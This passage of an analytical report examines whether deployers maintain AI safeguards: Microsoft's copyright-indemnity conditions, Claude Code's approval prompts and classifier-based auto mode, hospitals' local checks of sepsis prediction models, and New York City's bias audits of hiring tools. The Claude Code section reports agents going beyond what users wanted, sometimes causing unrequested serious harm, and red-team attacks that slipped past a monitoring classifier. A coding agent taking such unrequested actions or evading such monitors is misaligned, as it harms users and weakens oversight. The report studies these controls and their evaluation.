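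The only conditions on image generation and other uses of Azure OpenAI are the system prompt and the testing. By March 2026, Microsoft's page also had a section on Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own AI agents. SAMexpert reports that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio lose coverage for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there.

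When Microsoft adds a mitigation for an existing service, customers generally have six months after publication to adopt it. Requirements for a new service, feature, model or use case can apply from launch. SAMexpert points out that Microsoft can change the list of required mitigations without amending the main contract, because the list is separate from it. A company whose lawyers review only the contract each year could therefore lose its cover without noticing.

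Customers have to send Microsoft proof only if they ask it to defend them. They must then show that they met every relevant requirement and hand over their test report.

### Which conditions reward maintenance

The safe course for deployers is to leave the filters on all the time, because a copyright claim concerns a particular piece of output and they cannot know in advance which piece somebody will sue over. Many deployers, however, may reasonably expect never to be sued. Microsoft runs and updates the classifiers, so leaving the filters on is most of what this condition requires of deployers.

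The system prompt requirement is much closer to a formality. Microsoft supplies sample wording that customers can paste in, and they meet the requirement as long as the product includes a suitable instruction, even if a new model responds to it differently.

The testing requirement is harder to classify. The customer has to run real tests, and a company that found its chatbot reproducing song lyrics but only filed the report would not qualify. But Microsoft sets no interval for repeating the tests and does not expressly require a new test when the customer changes models. A company that tested thoroughly in December 2023 could arguably produce the same report in 2026, after replacing its model twice. Microsoft might dispute this, but the list gives customers little reason to expect that. Requiring a retest after every change of model would cost more but give customers a much stronger incentive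 to maintain their controls.

Labelling copied code instead of blocking it creates continuing work, because somebody has to read each label and comply with the licence it cites. If nobody does, that output is not covered.

To be covered, customers must adopt the mitigations Microsoft lists within six months, and they get no extra cover for acting on their own initiative. If an engineer at one company notices a new kind of copying, fixes it the same week and tells Microsoft, that company has the same cover as a rival that waits until Microsoft lists a mitigation and adopts it in the fifth month.

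None of these documents reports how many customers meet the conditions or how many have loosened their filters. Microsoft hosts the filters, so it could presumably count the customers who have raised a threshold or switched off jailbreak detection. The test reports would be harder to count because customers keep them until a claim arises. The commitment shows that a developer can give customers a financial reason to maintain a safety control, but it is unknown whether customers maintain their controls any better as a result.

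### Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software largely by itself, editing files and running commands on the user's computer. For a long time, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or give standing permission for actions of that kind. A content filter checks every message in the same way, but an approval prompt protects the user only if somebody reads it, and a person who has already approved many harmless commands may read the next prompt less carefully.

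Users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, and calls the fading of their attention "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users' responses to plans are a better comparison. When Claude Code sets out a plan for a whole task and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to refuse when the decision is substantial. But they may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as preferring a different program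 design.

Users' settings are better evidence, because changing them takes a deliberate act. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for some commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose permissions were nearly as broad. The share with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These settings show that many users did not want to be asked for approval, though not what they thought about safety.

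Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it could do no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

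Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers missed the danger even early on. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. Programmers protecting their employer's database would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, its replacement for the prompts. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, blocks those it judges dangerous and lets the rest go ahead. It blocked 89% of the commands and caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on having no prompts, but "arguably" a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends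 human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real customers.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. It published the experiment to support that decision, which is a reason for some caution about the figures. But it also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier. Apollo supplied simulated attacks that the classifier had missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Here the developer actively maintained the control, and the companies that use Claude Code did not have to do anything.

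### Reading every step or watching the whole

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, which might mean that they have stopped supervising the agent or that they have found a better way to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They stop it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's message and the agent's stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

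Anthropic interprets the fall in individual approvals as a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the fall is no more worrying than a manager no longer approving every email a new employee sends.

The other reading is that people stop paying attention to the prompts, turn them off, and don't replace them with much. The Decoder, an AI news site, was less impressed than Anthropic by the same data, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". The share of turns that users interrupt nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%, but that still leaves 91% without an interruption.

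Neither reading follows from the interruption rate, because people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not listed among the common reasons. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of how closely users are watching.

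The comparison between new and experienced users also has a problem. People who like automatic approval may use Claude Code more, and so reach 750 sessions sooner. The experienced group would then contain more of them even if nobody had changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session would show whether they changed.

To decide between the readings, we would need to know how many actions someone should have stopped, and how many of those users stopped in time. Timing matters because approval comes before an action, while an interruption often comes after it. A user who is watching can undo a bad edit to a file but may be too late to save a deleted database. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. That favours watching over approving each action in ordinary work, but watching gives little protection against the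 rare action that cannot be undone.

It would be better still to run an experiment in which researchers randomly assign experienced programmers to approve each step or to watch the agent work. Both groups would do realistic tasks with the same dangerous-looking action planted in them. If the watchers caught it more often, that would support Anthropic's reading. The study of 1,053 testers shows that people are bad at reading prompts, but it had no group of watchers, so it doesn't show whether people are good at watching. Records of how long users looked at each prompt would also help, since someone who approves a long command in half a second has not read it.

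Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is also inconclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier takes the person's place. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also doesn't measure how well people monitor the AI.

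### From users to organisations

A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading is not necessarily a deployer neglecting a control. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions do not separate hobbyists from employees of companies with rules about AI tools. Careless approval may matter less at a company, where a colleague may review the code before release and the agent may have no access to anything valuable. But an employee with a deadline may click faster than a hobbyist.

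Anthropic's API data are more direct evidence about deployers, because they cover thousands of customers who build their own agents. Claude judged that 80% of the actions these agents took had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. A person was involved in 67% of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, though Claude may also have missed reviews that took place outside the traffic it could see. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only whether a safeguard seemed to be present, so they would include approval prompts that nobody read.

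Independent researchers have not yet been able to fill this gap with Anthropic's data. Anthropic concedes that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address, and in spring 2026 it ran a pilot that let three outside institutions study how people use Claude. One was the AI evaluator METR, which studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. But Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise customers and API users, the customers most likely to be organisations.

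Organisations have means of control that individuals lack. An administrator can set the approval mode in which every employee's sessions start, turn auto mode off for the whole organisation, or add rules for actions that the classifier must always refuse, even when an employee asks for them. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because approval fatigue was pushing engineers towards skipping the checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Both companies looked at how their staff worked and changed the control to suit, but Anthropic chose them as success stories, so they are weak evidence about customers in general.

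These settings can also keep a company's security policy accurate when a developer changes a default. Suppose the policy states that a person approves every command an AI agent runs, and the company has relied on Claude Code's default to make this true. When Anthropic changed the default, the policy could have become false for new sessions even though no one at the company had changed anything. A Team administrator who had already set the default would have seen no change. For Enterprise customers, auto mode remained optional in August, and Anthropic said in October that it would email their administrators before changing the default.

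Administrators can require approval prompts, but they cannot ensure that users read them. In its February study, Anthropic advised against requiring a person to approve every action, saying that such rules add friction without necessarily adding safety. Yet its usage policy requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations about individuals, such as medical advice. The two positions are compatible if reviewers see a few important decisions, such as the plans that Claude Code users often reject, but they are harder to reconcile if a nurse must approve hundreds of drafts in a morning.

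An organisation can check whether its employees read approval prompts as it would check any human reviewer, by planting an obvious error. It can show a dangerous command in a real prompt and ensure, as in Anthropic's experiment, that the command does nothing if somebody approves it.

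## Hospitals checking prediction models supplied by vendors

American hospitals are among the few deployers that anyone has surveyed nationally about how they maintain AI. Most of them run prediction models, which estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to fall, miss an appointment or develop a dangerous infection. Many of these models come from the company that sells the hospital its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Most hospitals say they check the models' accuracy on their own patients, though independent hospitals are much less likely to say so. The surveys give little idea of how thorough the checks are.

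### Why a model needs checking on local patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt fluids and antibiotics save lives, so early warning is useful. A sepsis model repeatedly calculates a risk score from data in a patient's record, such as temperature, pulse and blood tests. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

A model can be less useful in a hospital where fewer patients develop the condition it predicts. Suppose a model catches 80% of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. In a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, staff get 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones. In a hospital where only 10 in 1,000 do, they get 8 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so 96% of the alerts are wrong. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts, much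 as some of Claude Code's users seem to approve commands by reflex.

Error rates also vary between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic Systems did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. One possible reason is that very ill patients often have alarming test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

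Accuracy can also change within one hospital if a new laboratory machine, a new cancer ward or a vendor update alters the data or the model. A successful alert can also look like a false alarm in a later check. If a nurse acts on the alert and antibiotics stop the infection in time, the record shows an alert but no sepsis. Whoever checks the model therefore needs to know how staff respond to alerts, as well as how to calculate an error rate.

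### The Epic sepsis model

By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model. Epic's fact sheet listed the model's accuracy as 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. These percentages are the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model would have an AUC of 100%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

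Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They got an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that in the same study the model caught 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

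When testing the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. An alert at that point helps no one, and it may be accurate only because the record already shows that a doctor suspects sepsis. A hospital that repeated the test but kept those scores could make the same model look much more accurate on the same patients.

Other outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest matches the top of Epic's range, so Epic's figures may have been right for some hospitals, but a hospital that relied on the fact sheet could not tell whether it was one of them.

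Epic later built a second version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much higher than Michigan's 0.63, but they come from different hospitals, so the figures are not directly comparable. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan for false alarms and silence some alerts. They also write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally, which seems to conflict with what hospitals say in surveys.

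Here the developer did much of the maintenance, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its auto mode classifier. But hospitals that had carefully tested the first version, and perhaps adjusted its threshold, would have to repeat that work on the new version.

### Epic's free software for checking models

In May 2024 Epic released Seismometer, free, open-source software that hospitals can use to test models on their own patients. Epic says it automates the most time-consuming part of testing, which is collecting the data and mapping them to a common format, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). A dashboard then breaks down the model's performance by demographic group. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* adds that Epic also intended the software for monitoring models over time.

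There is very little evidence on how many hospitals use Seismometer. *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (Gamble, 2025) names Michigan Medicine as an early adopter that used Seismometer to check its sepsis model. Michigan Medicine had already tested a sepsis model on almost 40,000 hospitalisations without the tool, so its example is very weak evidence that the software helps hospitals with few analysts. Epic's project page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, shows 244 stars and 36 copies. Anyone with an account can add to either number, so neither is a reliable measure of hospital use.

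A hospital using Seismometer must also make the harder decisions itself, including which patients count as having had sepsis, how many missed cases are too many, and whether to change the threshold or switch the model off. It could install the dashboard and truthfully tell a surveyor that it monitors its models, even if nobody looks at the dashboard.

### What hospitals report

Most of the national figures come from two analyses of a federally funded survey that the American Hospital Association runs on hospitals' information technology. The association invites the chief executive of every American hospital to take part and asks for answers from the person who knows most about the hospital's systems, typically the chief information officer.

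Nong and colleagues (2025) used the answers from 2023 in a *Health Affairs* paper. MedTech Dive reports that about 65% of hospitals (1,696) used prediction models connected to their records. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. A test for bias might compare how often the model raises false alarms for patients of different races.

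Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed two years of the survey for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). The survey was answered by 2,547 hospitals in 2023 (a 58% response rate) and 2,253 in 2024 (51%). The share using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. Of the 1,587 hospitals using it in the 2024 sample, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

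The two analyses seem to disagree about 2023. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals checked accuracy and 73% checked bias, far above Nong's 61% and 44%, although both used the same survey and the same number of hospitals. The difference is probably because the higher figures include every hospital that had evaluated even a few of its models. When Chang and colleagues counted only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, the figures were 63% and 44%, nearly the same as Nong's. McDill (2025) wrote in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias, but this is probably true only if the count is limited to hospitals that evaluated all or most of their tools.

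The share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Some of the rise may be because the two surveys did not cover exactly the same hospitals. In 2024, the first year the survey covered monitoring after launch, 58% monitored all or most of their models.

Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about checks after launch. If those answers are included in the total, as the notes to the figures suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had evaluated no models for accuracy. Another department may have tested the models without telling the chief information officer, but it is not a good sign when the person who knows most about a hospital's systems can't say whether anyone has tested them.

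### Who is responsible for the checks

In 2024, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, while 3% said that no one on the list was accountable. Hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), department heads (60%), another committee that oversees decision-support software (56%) and a senior executive (55%). Only 41% named IT staff, which may explain some of the "don't know" answers.

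Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models that a bank uses. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because the three groups in a bank have different jobs and the auditors check the work of the other two. The hospital survey did not cover what each party does. Four accountable parties might catch one another's mistakes, or each might assume that another had run the test. Someone accountable for a test may also not know how to do one. For example, a department head may sign off an evaluation that a vendor's employee prepared.

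### Independent hospitals check much less

The differences between hospitals are larger than the change from year to year. These figures are for 2024 and seem to use the stricter count of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
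| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the largest records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those belonging to systems also widened. In a year, the share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Nearly all of the national improvement therefore came from system members.

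Some of those hospitals may not have made their own decisions. A system with thirty hospitals can buy one model, test it once and give the same answers for all thirty. Among for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, the share that reported checking for accuracy was the same as the share that reported checking for bias in both years (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024). That would be surprising if each hospital had made its own checks. The national percentages probably represent far fewer separate organisations than hospitals.

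The evidence on whether the vendor matters is mixed. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that had developed their own models reported local checks more often than those using a model from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This makes sense, because hospitals that can build a model can usually test one, and hospitals that use a vendor's model may assume the vendor has already tested it. Yet in the federal figures, customers of the largest records vendor, presumably Epic, check their models far more than other hospitals do.

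Both findings can be true because hospitals often use models from several sources. In 2024, 80% of users had models from their records vendor, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some themselves. Among the largest vendor's customers, 56% had built their own, compared with 38% of other users, so many of them have staff who know how to test a model. The survey can't show which models they tested. A hospital could examine its own models closely, leave the vendor's untested and still report that it had evaluated most of them.

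### Too few analysts, and sometimes too few patients

The most obvious explanation for these differences is a lack of staff and expertise. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, which can afford analysts, did more local checking. Their suggested reasons for a hospital not checking include cost and a lack of technical capacity, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They also suggested that some hospitals underestimate the harm a model could do, have no financial incentive to check, or think that nobody requires them to. They did not measure any of these possible reasons.

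Checking a sepsis model takes a lot of skilled work. Someone has to extract months of scores, establish from the records which patients had sepsis and when it began, discard the scores that came too late to help, and check how well the rest predicted sepsis. Then someone has to persuade the doctors to accept a different threshold. A hospital with one overworked IT manager may care about its patients and still skip this work.

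A small hospital may also have too few patients to learn much from a test. Suppose it treats 30 people for sepsis in a year and the model flags 10 of them. That is a third, but with so few cases the model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The hospital could wait several years for more cases, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then. It would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals, which is far easier for hospitals that belong to a larger system.

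Requiring every hospital to test its models would probably do little for a hospital in this position. The hospital might give up a useful model, or commission a cheap report that satisfies the rule but provides no useful information. Funding a shared analyst, or requiring the vendor to run the test for the hospital, would address the actual obstacle. But a requirement might work well if hospitals are skipping checks because no one has told them to do any.

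Epic's free software could help to distinguish between these explanations, because it makes testing cheaper without giving hospitals any new duty to test. If checking rose afterwards among Epic's smaller customers, but not among similar hospitals with other vendors, that would suggest cost had been the obstacle. The 2024 survey was too early to show this, because it ran from April to September and Epic released the software in May. Later rounds could show it, provided that no other new difference arose between Epic's customers and the other hospitals.

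### What "evaluated" may mean

The survey question was what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A hospital could truthfully count its sepsis model whether it tested the model once, in 2019, or tests it every month. The item on checks after launch covers "evaluation or monitoring", so a single review six weeks after installation would qualify. The survey does not cover dated tests, repaired faults or unprompted changes, which would be signs of active maintenance.

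The answers are even weaker evidence because the question included the words "or health system". If a system tests a model at its large city hospital, its rural hospitals can also answer yes, although their patients may be quite different. The accuracy of Epic's model depended on how many patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, so a good result at the city hospital offers limited reassurance about how the model will perform at the rural ones.

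The term "models" also includes administrative tools. In 2024, 67% of the hospitals using predictive AI applied it to scheduling and 61% to billing. A hospital that has tested eight of its ten models has tested most of them, even if it hasn't tested its sepsis model.

These answers are also self-reported, and officials are unlikely to understate their diligence to an industry association and the federal government. About half of hospitals did not respond in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but could not correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had no checks to report. The American Hospital Association, in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025), calls it positive that most hospitals evaluate their AI, but acknowledges "variation in depth".

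Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. A surveyor could choose one model at each hospital, preferably one that affects treatment, and ask to see the records of its last test and of any changes the hospital made as a result.

Hospitals can probably check their AI more easily than most deployers can. They usually learn eventually which patients had sepsis, so they can compare a sepsis model's scores with the diagnoses. A shop whose chatbot gives poor advice about blood pressure may never hear what happened to the customer. Hospitals also employ people trained to interpret test results, and they answer to regulators and courts when patients come to harm. Among independent hospitals with predictive AI, 41% say they have checked most of their models for accuracy. Small firms with chatbots seem unlikely to do better, though nobody has asked them the same question.

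### The end of compulsory disclosure

To test a model properly, a hospital needs to know something about how the vendor built it. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any prediction tool supplied with it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include the patients the tool is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools. The rule applied to vendors, and hospitals could ignore the information.

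The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that sets these standards, is removing both requirements. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Both rounds of the hospital survey took place before the disclosure requirement began, so they cannot show whether it led to more or better checks. The requirement will have ended before another round could show this.

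ONC based the change partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. When it first proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC also argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that vendors with fewer requirements will have more time to support providers' particular needs.

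Nurses are unlikely to read about a model's training data during a shift. That information is most useful to the committees that choose and test the models, and 66% of hospitals using predictive AI have such a committee. If the committees also ignored the disclosures, nobody was using them and ONC is right to stop requiring them, but low use at the bedside doesn't show whether the committees did. The American Hospital Association, whose members would know, asked ONC to keep the requirements unchanged, TechTarget reported in *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

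Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would fall on them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC answered the general complaint that deregulation moves costs from vendors to providers by saying that customers probably already pay for the removed features. It expects vendors to spend their savings on new technology rather than cut prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, and it could propose its next rule before the end of the year.

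Vendors may keep publishing the information voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts. A system with forty hospitals will probably get what it asks for, because a vendor would not want to lose such a large customer. An independent hospital with 25 beds has much less bargaining power and is also less likely to employ anyone who could test the model without the vendor's help.

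## Yearly bias audits of hiring software in New York City

The federal disclosure rule for hospital software applied only to vendors, but New York City's law on hiring software applies to the employers that use it. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on certain hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Few seem to have done so. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

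These employers are deployers, since most lease their tools from vendors. The city can fine them but, unlike a developer, cannot cut off their software, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how deployers treat developers' rules.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give each candidate a score, ranking or category. The law defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion, so it can cover a tool that only rejects applicants in the first round.

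To fall within the law, the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, treats a tool as doing so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

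An employer whose tool meets any of these tests must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative process. The employer has to grant that request only if another law, such as one on disability, requires it, although DLA Piper calls this a right to "opt out".

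Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so employers can't easily calculate what they risk.

The law sets no pass mark for the audit, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool however unequal its results are, provided the employer publishes them. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The city relied on publicity to encourage employers to choose fairer tools.

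### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool screens CVs from 300 men and 200 women and passes 120 men and 60 women to a recruiter, the selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Equal rates would give 1. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

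American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to examine an employer's hiring more closely. Local Law 144 does not mention this "four-fifths rule", which is only a rule of thumb, but employers and vendors tend to aim for it. The hypothetical employer would have reached 0.8 if its tool had passed four more women.

It could also have improved the ratio by choosing different data:

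| Period | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 40 of 100 | 12 of 80 | 0.38 |
| May to December | 80 of 200 | 48 of 120 | 1.00 |
| Whole year | 120 of 300 | 60 of 200 | 0.75 |

New York City's law lets employers exclude particular periods from a bias audit as long as they disclose this, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing. Leaving out the first four months, for example, could make a tool appear perfectly even-handed even if the full data showed bias. The exclusion may be reasonable if the vendor replaced the model in May, because the earlier figures describe software that the employer no longer uses. But if the vendor replaces the model a month after the employer posts its results, the website may describe the old model for another eleven months.

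The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates. A tool that picked CVs at random would score close to 1 with enough applicants.

### Audits from 18 of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as job seekers would (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed.

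Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

These percentages describe an unusual group of employers. Most had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships. The researchers had also added employers from a pilot search for published audits, which probably raised the percentage. But the students may have overlooked some documents, and the emails to employers turned up two more audits.

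The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. It may have posted its audit somewhere obscure or kept it private. It may also be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that showed compliance but could not calculate a violation rate, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

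Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found more audits. They collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still a small number for a city with thousands of employers, but it remains unclear how many there should be.

The published results were very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined falling below 0.8. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people working under the law. Yet auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers may have published only favourable audits or chosen favourable data. They may also have fixed problems before publishing, which would be a good outcome, but readers can't tell which happened from the published results.

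There is some evidence that employers publish audits selectively. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence.

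Publication is therefore a poor measure of whether an employer maintains the control. An employer that keeps its audit private breaks the law, even if it has maintained the control by auditing and repairing its tool. It can also meet the audit requirement by posting an impact ratio of 0.6 every year and changing nothing.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some probably use no automated tools. Others may have decided this based on how much weight they give a tool's output. Groves and colleagues know of no product that entirely replaces human hiring decisions, so an employer's duties usually depend on whether its tool "substantially assists" the people who decide.

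Two employers might buy the same CV-scoring software. One ranks applicants by score and interviews the top ten. The other has a written policy of giving the score the same weight as work experience and a recruiter's opinion. Only the first needs an audit. If recruiters at the second follow the policy, that employer obeys the law and relies less on a tool that may be biased, which is arguably a good outcome.

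But suppose 900 people apply to the second employer, and its recruiters open only the 50 CVs with the highest scores. The score then decides who gets considered, despite the policy, and the employer probably does need an audit. It still has a document explaining why the requirement does not apply, so an outsider could discover the problem only by watching the recruiters work. The employer's lawyers may not know either, particularly if the recruiters read every CV when the lawyers gave their advice and started relying on the score later, when they were busy.

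Some employers seem to have been unsure whether the law applied to them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others said they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that does not by itself exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other criterion. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

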